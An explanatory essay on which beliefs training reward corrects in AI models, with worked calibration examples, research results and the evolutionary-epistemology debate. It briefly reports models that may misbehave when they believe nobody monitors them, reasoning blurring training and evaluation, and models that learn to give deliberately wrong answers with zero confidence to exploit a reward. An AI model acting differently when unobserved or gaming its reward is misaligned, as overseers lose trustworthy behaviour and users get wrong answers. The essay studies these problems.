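# Beliefs beyond the reach of task reward in trained AI systems

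## What does it mean for a belief to lie beyond the reach of reward?

Developers train modern AI models by scoring their outputs and adjusting the models to raise the scores, which also shapes what the models believe. Suppose a coding model is wrong about the order of a function's arguments. Its programs crash and fail the tests that determine the score, so further training corrects the mistake. Now suppose the same model is wrong about whether anyone monitors its work. If the monitor has no influence on the score, the programs pass or fail exactly as before. The belief about monitoring is then beyond the reach of reward, because being wrong doesn't lower the score.

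Such a belief can still matter a great deal once the model is in use. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) of OpenAI warn about models whose good behaviour depends on expecting to be watched. This kind of model may misbehave in real use if it wrongly concludes that nobody is monitoring it.

### How training scores a model

A large language model learns in stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model predicts each next word in a very large body of text. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the model gives more probability to the words that actually came next.

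Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes later. The model acts, for instance by writing a program or answering a question, and receives a score. The algorithm then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The task reward is the score for how well the model did its task. Some task rewards come from human ratings, or from a second model that imitates human raters. Others, called verifiable rewards, come from an automatic check.

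*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning models, gives an example. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a box so that a simple rule could compare it with the known solution. For code, the developers ran the model's program against a fixed set of tests. The total reward was the equally weighted sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward. The developers did not use neural reward models for these reasoning tasks because they had seen models learn to exploit them.

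Even a mechanical check rewards only what it measures. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on post-training, describes a model that cannot yet solve its problems but can easily put a number in a box. Its format score rises to the maximum while its accuracy stays near zero. Training has taught the model to give well-formatted wrong answers, because formatting was the part of the reward it could earn.

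Developers also train models in ways that involve no task reward. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes three steps on its Alignment Science Blog. One is synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model further on invented documents to implant a chosen belief. Here the documents agree with the constitution that sets out Claude's intended character. The others are training on model answers to difficult questions and RL in a varied set of environments. All three lowered the rate at which Claude misbehaved in test scenarios unlike those it had trained on. The documents can change what a model believes about itself. But the score at that step measures how well the model predicts the documents, and a model could predict a flattering description of its character very well without fitting it.

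### Belief and report

Here, a belief is information a model relies on across tasks, and a report is what the model states when asked. If a coding model always calls a function correctly but describes its arguments in the wrong order in conversation, it has a true belief about the order but gives a false report.

Training can lead a model to say things it doesn't believe. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, examine the usual scoring of factual questions, which gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points by guessing and zero by admitting it doesn't know. Guessing scores higher on average whenever the chance of being right is above zero. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly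 higher than GPT-5-mini by this measure, although o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

A model can therefore state a wrong date confidently without confidently believing it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that a model's internal activity carries signals about whether its answer is accurate. That activity can contain information about uncertainty that the answer leaves out.

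Sometimes it is unclear whether a model holds a single belief. Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied a version of OpenAI's o3 model partway through RL and read the reasoning it wrote before acting. Late in training, some of its reasoning about grading and oversight had become so elaborate that they struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in training. Models sometimes used "evaluation" and "training" interchangeably, or went back and forth between the two.

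### The claim in three parts

Training removes errors that cost reward. It does not remove errors that cost none. So some of a model's beliefs stay wrong, or drift.

A belief is disciplined when errors in it lower the training score enough for training to correct them. Whether a belief is disciplined depends on how the developers set up the training, not just on what the belief is about. For example, if the developers start deducting points for whatever a monitor catches, a false belief about the monitor lowers the score, and training starts to correct it.

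Drift is a change in a belief during training that is not driven by whether the belief is true. It can happen because training for better task performance puts pressure on everything inside a model, including parts that have little to do with the task. It can also happen because a false belief raises the model's reward. For example, a model might assume that hidden tests will always check its code. If that assumption makes it write more careful code, and that code scores better, training will strengthen the assumption whether or not any hidden tests exist.

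The conclusion follows from these two statements only if two further conditions hold, and most of the dispute is about these conditions. First, the model must have errors on untested matters, whether from pretraining or later training. Second, correcting its tested beliefs must not also correct the untested ones. Some researchers expect that it would, in which case reward would reach much further than the tasks themselves.

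A belief beyond the reach of reward can still be true. A model may have learned from its pretraining text that AI companies commonly log conversations. That belief may be true of the company running the model, even if no reward ever tested it. But reward would not correct the belief if it were wrong, or if the company changed its practice.

### Does reality correct beliefs?

The claim departs from a well-known argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches the dangers of advanced AI. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky sharply distinguished what an AI believes from what it wants, arguing that questions about what the environment is like have close to a single answer. A system with a wrong belief makes wrong predictions, and "reality hits back". The training algorithm registers the failed prediction as a loss and adjusts the system.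 Training also repairs faulty ways of forming beliefs, because they too lead to bad predictions.

On this view, goals have no such anchor. Many goals are internally coherent, and many of those produce the same good behaviour on any limited range of test cases, so a system can pass every test and still have a goal its developers would reject. Yudkowsky concluded that a system's capabilities will carry over to new situations further than its good behaviour will.

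One reply to the half of Yudkowsky's argument about goals is that developers can score conduct too, so that bad goals lower the score. This works only where the goals show in the scored conduct. The same restriction applies to beliefs, which qualifies the half of his argument about them. The training algorithm, rather than reality, adjusts a model's parameters, using a score on a particular collection of texts and tasks. A false belief about whether a company keeps its logs leads to a failed prediction only if something in training depends on the logs. Otherwise, a model with the true belief and a model with the false one behave the same way and get the same score, just as two models with different goals can.

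*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, an essay reviewing the debate over Yudkowsky's claim, argues that perfect outside judgment is available only in narrow areas. A chess program can play a game to the end and record the winner, proof-checking software can confirm a formal proof, and tests can check whether a program works. No comparable check exists for moral philosophy, macroeconomics, military strategy or law.

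The essay also gives a reason to be cautious about the qualification. Human mathematicians built their subject without proof-checking software by developing a sense of which ideas fit together, and that sense improved with use. If training gives a model a similarly good sense of plausibility, the model could correct beliefs that scoring never affected. Yudkowsky's remark about faulty methods of forming beliefs allows for this. The present claim is compatible with that remark, since it is only that training won't necessarily punish a belief for being false.

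### What pretraining tests

One objection is that pretraining covers nearly every subject. Its text includes arguments about ethics, papers on AI monitoring and descriptions of how language models behave. A model with false beliefs about any of these should predict the text badly and so have a higher loss.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) supports this idea with a mathematical example. Each document makes two statements, such as the birthplaces of two people. A fraction ρ of the documents are truthful, and the rest give birthplaces each chosen at random from a list of *n* places. A model that has learned the facts but does not distinguish the two kinds of document should give the correct second birthplace a probability of ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*. With half the documents truthful and four places on the list, this is 62.5%. A model that could distinguish them would give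 the correct place a probability of 100% in truthful documents and 25% in the others. Its predictions would be better on average, so pretraining favors keeping track of truth.

This calculation assumes that false statements are random, but many human errors are systematic. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, compared the two cases by training small language models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once solved correctly and once incorrectly. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training text would give the correct solution 50% of the probability.

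| Errors in the training text | Probability on the correct solution, 86-million-parameter model |
|---|---|
| Random | 59.0% |
| One consistent false rule for each type of problem | 48.8% |

The slight shortfall below 50% arose because the wrong solutions were shorter and therefore easier to predict. Models with up to 3.08 billion parameters showed the same contrast on a larger set of problems. When the text contained the false rule four times as often as the correct one, the models preferred the false answer in 90% of comparisons. Krestnikov argues that models compress the text they are trained on, whether or not it is true.

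One false rule did lose ground to the truth, but it spoiled only the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger, and ordinary text offers many more chances to detect that a false system contradicts something else. Still, a popular misconception about AI or ethics looks more like a consistent rule than like random noise, so prediction alone may not correct it.

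Models trained on ordinary text show a related weakness. More pretraining does not reliably teach them to tell truth from plausibility. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined saved copies of open models from many points in pretraining. They showed each copy obviously true and obviously false claims, then asked about common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. Performance jumped up and down as pretraining went on, with models switching between true answers and ones that merely sounded true. On a different test, which encouraged the model to copy a pattern instead of doing arithmetic, a 32-billion-parameter model fell from 81% to zero and returned to nearly 82% within a short stretch of training. Results on standard benchmarks stayed steady throughout. Larger models did better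 but showed the same swings on harder tasks.

Training text also covers some facts thinly. Kalai and colleagues show that this leads to errors even when the text itself has none. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

The largest gap concerns the model's own situation. The pretraining text was written before the model existed, so it can describe earlier or imagined AI systems but not how this model will turn out or who will watch it. Developers sometimes rely on this gap. For example, Anthropic ran experiments on two Claude models that it had pretrained before publishing a particular set of safety tests, which guaranteed that the tests were not in either model's pretraining data. Such a model can only infer from older text what its developers will do next, and even a sensible inference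 can be wrong.

### The beliefs in dispute

Researchers disagree about how far training keeps beliefs accurate in four domains.

- **Rarely tested facts.** These include one-off details such as an obscure person's birthday, which the text may mention once and no task may ever require.
- **Oversight.** A model can be wrong about whether it is in a test or in real use, and about who is watching.
- **The model's own values and behaviour.** A model's account of what it wants, or of how it would act under pressure, may match the documents it trained on better than it matches its conduct.
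- **Moral and philosophical questions.** No automatic check exists for these, and *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* argues that training a model to agree with human values can itself suppress or distort its philosophical reasoning.

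## Why does training correct some false beliefs and not others?

A training algorithm works only with a model's output, a score for that output, and the model's parameters (weights). It has no direct access to the model's beliefs, so it corrects only the false ones that affect the score.

### From a score to a change in the weights

For each weight, the algorithm estimates how much the score would change if the weight increased slightly. The full list of these estimates is the gradient. The algorithm then moves every weight a little in the direction that improves the score, and the step size determines how far.

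In RL, an automatic check usually shows whether a whole answer is right, but not which words to change. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao et al., 2026) describes a common solution, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 point. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the words of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the question has no effect on the model.

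A belief sits between the weights and the words. By the chain rule of calculus, a weight's effect on the score by way of a belief is a product of three factors:

effect of the weight on the belief × effect of the belief on the output × effect of the output on the score

If any factor is zero, the product is zero. A coding model's belief about whether anyone monitors it may have no effect on the programs it writes, which makes the middle factor zero. Or the belief may change only the comments in the code, which don't affect the test results, so the last factor is zero. In either case, the score puts no pressure on the belief, whether it is true or false.

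This holds on average, but individual training steps are noisier. In standard GRPO, every word of an answer gets the same credit or blame. If a model remarks in its reasoning that nobody is watching, and that attempt succeeds, training makes the remark more likely. The effect cancels out over many attempts if the remark is unrelated to success. But if the remark tends to accompany a more successful style of reasoning, training keeps making the remark more likely.

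### Four ways an error can escape correction

**The belief affects no output.** The coding model and its monitor are an example, and more training of the same kind won't help.

**Some false beliefs matter only in situations that never come up in training.** A delivery agent might be wrong about which roads flood. If it never rains in training, the mistake never lowers the agent's reward, but it could cause serious problems on the first rainy day of real use.

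Training can also miss a situation because the model never brings it about. Yuan (2026), in *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, studied small models that read a message and assign a probability to each option on a list, such as the possible categories of a bank customer's request. The training data recorded only whether the chosen option was right, so options that the system never chose were "unconstrained". In Yuan's main dataset, 58% of the recorded mistakes involved an option other than the system's top-ranked one. Those records existed only because the system chose with some randomness. If it had always chosen its top-ranked option, training would have had no evidence about the others.

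**Training can leave a false belief uncorrected when another error offsets it.** Suppose an agent has a meeting at 9:00, and the journey takes 20 minutes. The agent believes that the meeting is at 9:10 and that the journey takes 30 minutes, so it leaves at 8:40 and arrives on time. If the score depends only on punctuality, it is perfect, and training corrects neither belief. Correcting only the belief about the journey would lower the score, because the agent would leave at 8:50 and arrive ten minutes late. More varied training can expose such errors. For example, a phone call at 9:00 would reveal the mistake about the time, because it requires no journey. Philosophers have raised a similar possibility about evolved minds.

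**The error itself earns reward.** *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient with a fever and pain in the lower right abdomen, which could mean appendicitis or a kidney stone. Suppose the evidence makes appendicitis 60% likely and a kidney stone 40% likely. A model that names the two diagnoses at those rates is right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while a model that always names appendicitis is right 60% of the time. A reward for the single correct answer therefore pushes the probability of saying "appendicitis" toward 100%, which is far too high if someone reads it as the model's degree of belief.

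More training makes an error worse if the error is rewarded. If training never tests the error, it doesn't systematically correct or worsen it, though the belief can still change.

### How an untested belief drifts

Suppose an agent believes a route takes 30 minutes when it takes 20. A camera is recording the agent, and the agent gives this a probability of 0.9. The training penalty is the square of the agent's error about the route, and the camera has no effect on the score.

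Let *t* be the believed travel time. The penalty (*t* − 20)² has slope 2(*t* − 20). At 30 minutes the slope is 20, so with a step size of 0.1 the belief falls by 2 minutes, to 28. There the slope is 16, so the belief falls by another 1.6 minutes, to 26.4. Each step removes a fifth of the remaining error, and the belief settles at 20.

If the camera belief had its own weights, it would stay at 0.9. But a neural network uses the same weights for many purposes. Suppose a single weight *w*, starting at zero, affects both beliefs:

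- believed travel time = 30 − *w*
- believed probability of recording = 0.9 − 0.02*w*

Every minute of correction to the route now lowers the camera belief by 0.02.

| Training steps | Believed travel time (minutes) | Believed probability of recording |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 28.0 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 26.4 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 21.1 | 0.72 |
| End | 20.0 | 0.70 |

The agent is now right about the route, but drift has lowered its confidence that there is a camera from 0.9 to 0.7, even though the camera exists. Its confidence would have changed in exactly the same way if there were no camera, and the change would then have been an improvement by chance. If the agent had started out believing that the route took 15 minutes, the correction would have raised its confidence instead and made it certain that there was a camera.

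The coupling of 0.02 per minute is invented. In a real model the link between two beliefs might be negligible, or it might tend to make both more accurate. The example shows only that the error in one belief can grow while the penalty on another falls. Training could correct the camera belief if that belief affected the score and had at least one adjustable weight of its own.

### Confidence as a test case

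Researchers can test this account on real models by asking them to answer questions and state the probability that each answer is right. They can compare these probabilities with the actual results, and they can include or omit a score for confidence while keeping the questions the same.

Let *p* be the true probability that an answer is right and *q* the confidence the model states. If only correctness earns reward, the expected reward is *p* whatever *q* is, so nothing discourages the model from claiming certainty. Kalai and colleagues showed that guessing also earns more reward on average than declining to answer.

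Now subtract the squared gap between *q* and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. This penalty is the Brier score. The expected reward becomes

*p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The last term is never positive and is zero only when *q* = *p*, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the two rewards compare as follows.

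| Stated confidence | Expected reward, correctness only | Expected reward, squared error subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

A model that states its true chance *p* of being right earns *p*² on average, so it still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Bluffing can now lose points. For example, claiming certainty about an answer with a 40% chance of being right earns −0.2 on average, compared with zero for saying nothing.

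### What happened when researchers scored confidence

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested this reward, which they named reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on correctness alone and another on the combined reward. Both copies trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each with eight paragraphs of text. The researchers had removed none, one or both of the two paragraphs needed for each answer, so some questions were much harder than others.

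The main measure was expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If 100 answers have a stated confidence of 0.9 and 60 are right, the gap for that group is 0.3.

| Model | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 39.7% | 0.53 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 |

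Scoring confidence almost eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. When Damani and colleagues told the model rewarded only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model, whose reward also scored confidence, had an error of 0.09 even without the written analysis.

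A low calibration error doesn't prove that a model can recognise its mistakes. A model that is right 60% of the time could state 0.6 for every answer and have no calibration error. Researchers therefore also measure how often a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 being chance. The correctness-only model scored 0.50 and the RLCR model 0.69, so RLCR made the model somewhat better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

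Fan and colleagues ran another on–off test, using a method that takes a model's confidence from the relative probabilities of two reserved symbols and adjusts that confidence directly in training. Calibration collapsed when they set the weight of the calibration penalty to zero, and every positive weight they tried restored it. The most important factor was whether the confidence affected the training objective at all.

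These experiments measure what a model reports, which can leave out some of what it has learned. Fan and colleagues showed this for models trained on mathematics with a correctness-only reward. Instead of using the single confidence number a model wrote, they averaged all the numbers it might have written, weighted by their probabilities. This raised the chance that a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one from 0.78 to 0.86, so the models' output probabilities contained more information about which answers were wrong than the written numbers did. The calibration error barely changed, from 0.199 to 0.192, so the averages were still much too high.

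### Drift in confidence, and an attempt to stop it

Training that rewards only correctness can also raise a model's confidence. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a reward that did not include confidence. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and their measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The two overconfidence figures match those they report for confidence computed from the probabilities a model gives to its own text, so the rise probably concerns these probabilities.

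Ma and colleagues prove that, if nothing in training preserves variety, a model can earn the highest possible reward by putting all its probability on one correct answer. The appendicitis example follows the same logic. Concentrating probability this way is safe on questions the model can reliably solve, but the model also becomes nearly certain of its answers to questions it gets wrong.

The confidence that models state in words behaved differently. Its calibration error on five sets of mathematics problems fell from 0.435 to 0.372 under correctness-only training, while accuracy rose from 46.4% to 57.4%. A model that keeps claiming near certainty becomes better calibrated just by being right more often. But the score for how well stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones fell from 0.61 to 0.53, close to chance.

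Ma and colleagues argue that a single reward combining correctness and calibration creates a conflict in an overconfident model, because making right answers more likely tends to raise confidence, but better calibration means lowering it. Under certain assumptions, they prove that the two goals require changing the weights in opposing directions. Their alternative, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), rewards the reasoning and answer for correctness and separately rewards the confidence statement for being close to a target. Each reward affects only its own part of the response.

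The target is the average of that answer's score (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the success rate of the whole group of attempts. If six of eight attempts succeed, the target is 0.875 for a right answer and 0.375 for a wrong one. On the five sets of mathematics problems, DCPO had a calibration error of 0.128 and an accuracy of 60.8%, compared with 0.139 and 56.5% for RLCR. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation, DCPO's calibration error doubled to 0.258 and its accuracy fell to 57.3%.

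However, DCPO's confidence reward uses the unsquared distance to the target. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that this is not a proper scoring rule. Take the question that a model answers correctly in six of eight attempts, and suppose the model can't tell which attempts succeeded. It should state 0.75, but the reward favours mild overconfidence. Three quarters of the targets are 0.875, so stating 0.875 gives the smallest average distance, 0.125, compared with 0.1875 for stating 0.75.

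Later experiments also give conflicting results for DCPO. When Fan and colleagues trained the same base model on mathematics, DCPO's calibration error was 0.217, slightly worse than the 0.199 for correctness-only training, while RLCR's was 0.159. DCPO was the most accurate of the three, at 72.2%, and RLCR the least, at 68.2%. There is good evidence that scoring confidence helps, but the best way to do it isn't settled.

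### When the reward pays for wrong answers

Tan and colleagues compared many reward functions on small open models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Each function gives one reward for a right answer and another for a wrong answer, and both can depend on the model's stated confidence. Rewarding only correctness produced the most overconfident models. Rewarding correctness minus the squared error of the stated confidence produced well-calibrated models with mostly similar accuracy.

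Small changes to the reward had large effects. If the only reward term is a penalty for the squared error of its stated confidence, a model can earn a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence, and models learned to do this. On easy problems from one mathematics collection, accuracy was 95.4% with the correctness-only reward and 0.03% with the squared-error penalty alone.

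If the correctness reward stays the same but the penalty is doubled, an honest attempt earns 2*p*² − *p* on average, which is negative whenever *p* is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns zero, so the reward favours giving up on hard questions. Tan and colleagues saw this pattern on a modified version of HotpotQA.

| Difficulty | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, doubled penalty |
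|---|---|---|
| Easy | 62.7% | 53.0% |
| Medium | 42.5% | 23.2% |
| Hard | 21.0% | 9.6% |

Doubling the penalty made almost no difference on one mathematics dataset but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another.

Yuan found a related failure in a model that chooses from a list of options. The reward was a proper score of the probability the model gave to its chosen option. If the model gives the right option a probability of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.02, choosing the right option earns 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. Choosing the wrong one earns 1 − 0.02² = 0.9996, because the model correctly considered it unlikely. The reward thus encourages the model to choose options it has good reason to think are wrong. In one run, accuracy on a set of questions fell from 63.6% to 11.1%.

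In all these cases the scoring rule was proper, but the developers had applied it to the wrong thing or given it too much weight. The models gave wrong answers because training rewarded them for doing so, and they may still have had the knowledge needed to answer correctly.

### Does better calibration carry over to new subjects?

A model trained to state accurate confidence about mathematics might learn a general skill, or it might learn which confidence levels suit mathematics problems. Three groups tested trained models on new material. Each cell below shows the calibration error on the kind of question used in training, followed by the error on new material.

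| Training material, then new material | Before RL | Correctness only | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, then six other question sets (Damani and colleagues) | 0.53 / 0.40 | 0.37 / 0.46 | 0.03 / 0.21 | not tested |
| Mathematics, then five other question sets (Damani and colleagues) | 0.39 / 0.45 | 0.26 / 0.49 | 0.10 / 0.25 | not tested |
| Mathematics, then general reasoning (Wang and colleagues) | 0.344 / 0.469 | 0.315 / 0.515 | 0.145 / 0.312 | 0.122 / 0.324 |
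| Mathematics, then code (Fan and colleagues) | 0.472 / 0.418 | 0.199 / 0.315 | 0.159 / 0.228 | 0.217 / 0.330 |
| Code, then mathematics (Fan and colleagues) | 0.418 / 0.472 | 0.182 / 0.335 | 0.075 / 0.170 | 0.153 / 0.205 |

The third row comes from Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*.

The improvement partly carries over to new material. There, RLCR had a lower error than both the original model and the correctness-only model in all five comparisons, but its error was always 0.07 to 0.18 higher than on familiar material. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error on new subjects is often still high. DCPO's improvement carried over less reliably. After training on mathematics, DCPO did slightly worse on code than correctness-only training.

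Correctness-only training made calibration on new material worse than before RL in three comparisons and better in two. Changes in accuracy explain part of the difference. Fan and colleagues' correctness-only model, trained on code, improved from 43.9% to 56.4% on mathematics, which narrowed the gap between its high confidence and its accuracy. Wang and colleagues' model became slightly less accurate at general reasoning. Correctness-only training doesn't score confidence, so calibration error depended on what else the training changed.

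Even ordinary supervised training, in which a model learns from labelled examples, can leave a large gap in calibration between familiar and unfamiliar questions. Yuan's models had a calibration error of about 0.015 or less on familiar kinds of question, but as high as 0.22 when the sets of options were unfamiliar.

Wang and colleagues found that the problem occurs even within the subject a model was trained on. On the harder of two sets of mathematics problems, an RLCR model's accuracy was 39.1% lower, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The model had learned a reasonable average confidence but had not learned to lower it enough for hard questions.

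They attribute this to how RL explores. A model has to state a confidence of 0.3 sometimes to learn that doing so earns more reward. Before RL, the three models they examined gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, and even their wrong answers usually came with high confidence.

Wang and colleagues prove that the push toward any confidence value is proportional to how often the model already states it. For value *i*, stated with probability π*ᵢ*, the push is

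π*ᵢ* × (average reward for value *i* − average reward overall)

Training corrects a penalized error very slowly if the model rarely outputs the alternative. Suppose the true chance of being right is 0.3, and the model outputs 0.95 in 99% of its responses and 0.3 in the other 1%. The average squared error is 0.63 for 0.95 and 0.21 for 0.3, but the push toward the correct value is only about 0.004. If the model output each value half the time, the push would be about 0.106, some 25 times stronger.

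To address this, Wang and colleagues add a round of supervised training before RL. The model answers each question 50 times, and they replace its stated confidence with a target based on its actual success. They then choose an equal number of examples for each target value, so that the model also practices stating low and middling confidence. This reduced RLCR's error from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on general reasoning, and DCPO's error on general reasoning from 0.324 to 0.173. Much of the apparent failure to carry over to new subjects was therefore incomplete learning, although a substantial gap between familiar and new subjects remained.

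### How often leading models guess

The training experiments used small open models. AA-Omniscience, a factual knowledge test run by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, offers a useful comparison for the leading commercial models. The test deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined.

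In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), Artificial Analysis reported how often models guessed instead of declining when they didn't know the answer: 50% of the time for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), it reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, so a low rate alone does not make a model useful. The scores in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* reflect both knowledge and restraint. Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, at 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest overall score, 54 to Claude Fable 5.1's 46, because the test penalises wrong answers.

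These rates fit the view that knowing more facts doesn't by itself stop a model from guessing. They can't show which rewards produced the differences, or whether a model that guessed was aware of its uncertainty. AA-Omniscience would give the same mark to a model that guesses because it overestimates what it knows and to one that guesses because training rewarded guessing.

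## What does the debate about evolution and human belief show?

Natural selection acts on an animal's behaviour, much as task reward acts on a model's, so the animal's beliefs matter only as far as they change what it does. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such a process produces true beliefs. W. V. Quine was optimistic, arguing that creatures whose inductions are always wrong tend to die before they reproduce. *The selective advantage of representing correctly* (Nanay, 2023) starts from this argument.

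### A man who runs from a tiger

In *Evolution versus Naturalism*, Plantinga imagines a prehistoric man, Paul, who meets a hungry tiger. Paul takes the tiger for a large, friendly cat and wants to pet it, but believes the best way to pet it is to run away. He runs and survives, just as a man who ran out of fear would. Plantinga argues that many combinations of belief and desire would produce any given useful action, and that many of those beliefs are false.

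Plantinga, a Christian philosopher, argues that people who accept evolution and deny that God exists have reason to distrust their own minds, and therefore those two views as well. If the content of a belief has no influence on behaviour, truth is "invisible" to selection, and he puts the chance that human faculties are reliable at about 0.2. If content does influence behaviour, he puts it at 0.9. He gives the first case a probability of 0.7 and the second 0.3, so the overall chance is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41, though he calls the figures vague estimates.

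The example of Paul and the tiger contributes little to this result because it belongs to the second possibility, where Plantinga concedes a probability of 0.9. Most of the doubt comes from the 0.7, which rests on a disputed view of how the content of a belief in a physical brain could cause anything. A coding model's opinion of its monitor is a simpler case of an invisible belief if it never affects the programs the model writes, and this case requires no philosophical theory of mind.

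The usual reply to the tiger story is that one lucky mistake would not be enough to keep Paul alive. Law (2009), in *New draft Plantinga paper*, contrasts single false beliefs with unreliable mechanisms for producing beliefs. Suppose Paul learned from experience, by some general method, that running away from animals brings him closer to them. When he next hunts a deer, he will run away from it and go hungry. To survive, he would need a second strange desire to offset the error when he hunts, and another when he wants to reach his children. The agent's offsetting errors about its meeting and its journey were fragile for the same reason.

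Plantinga answers that Paul might believe that every plant and animal is a witch, and think of the tiger as "that witch". Nearly all his beliefs would then be false, yet he would still run from the right things. Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, object that selection can act only on variants that arise. Zebras did not evolve machine guns, however useful they would have been, because no ancestral zebra had one. Plantinga gives no reason to think that systems of witch beliefs were ever available for selection to act on.

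In the witch example, Paul is right about where the tiger is, how fast it moves and what it does to people. He is wrong only in believing that it is a witch. An error of this kind could last indefinitely because it doesn't change what he does.

Fitelson and Sober also reject the question of whether human faculties are reliable overall. They would divide beliefs by subject and estimate how reliable each group is. We would then expect evolution to have produced good judgment on practical matters and worse judgment in philosophy, theology and theoretical science.

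### When false alarms pay

Even on practical matters, less accurate beliefs can help an animal survive. In *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), the philosopher Stephen Stich argued that an animal that sees danger on slight evidence will have more false beliefs than a calmer one but may leave more descendants. Nanay illustrates this with two mice. One runs whenever anything approaches, even the shadow of a plane. The other waits until it smells a cat and sees whiskers. The first mouse is usually wrong about the danger, but it will escape a cat without whiskers, which will catch the second.

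Stich also drew on experiments that seem to show people reasoning badly. In *Rationality, Reliability, and Natural Selection*, Feldman (1988) replied that Stich's reading of some of those results lacked support, but agreed that natural selection need not favour reliable ways of forming beliefs.

Christopher Stephens's 2001 decision model separates what an animal believes from what it wants. This matters because an animal can act cautiously without believing anything false. Stephens concluded that selection favours reliable belief formation in a broad range of circumstances, but not all. The outcome depends largely on whether the same belief guides several decisions with different stakes.

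In an invented example, one rustle in ten comes from a tiger. A tiger attack does 100 units of harm, leaving a waterhole does 1, and abandoning a winter food store does 20.

| Place | Average loss from leaving | Average loss from staying | Animal that believes "10% chance of a tiger" | Animal that always believes "tiger" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterhole | 1 | 10 | Leaves, loses 1 | Leaves, loses 1 |
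| Food store | 20 | 10 | Stays, loses 10 on average | Leaves, loses 20 |

The false belief does no harm at the waterhole, and it harms the animal only when a second decision with different stakes depends on it.

Another exception comes from the categories an animal uses to think. In *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, Roche and Sober consider animals that all form beliefs about the same proposition. If a true belief always benefits an animal more than a false one, the animal with the lowest error rates does best. They then compare two frogs with different categories. The first believes either "fly or pellet" or "neither", so it is never wrong, but it eats every pellet. The second makes mistakes because it tries to tell flies from pellets, but it eats only what it takes for a fly.

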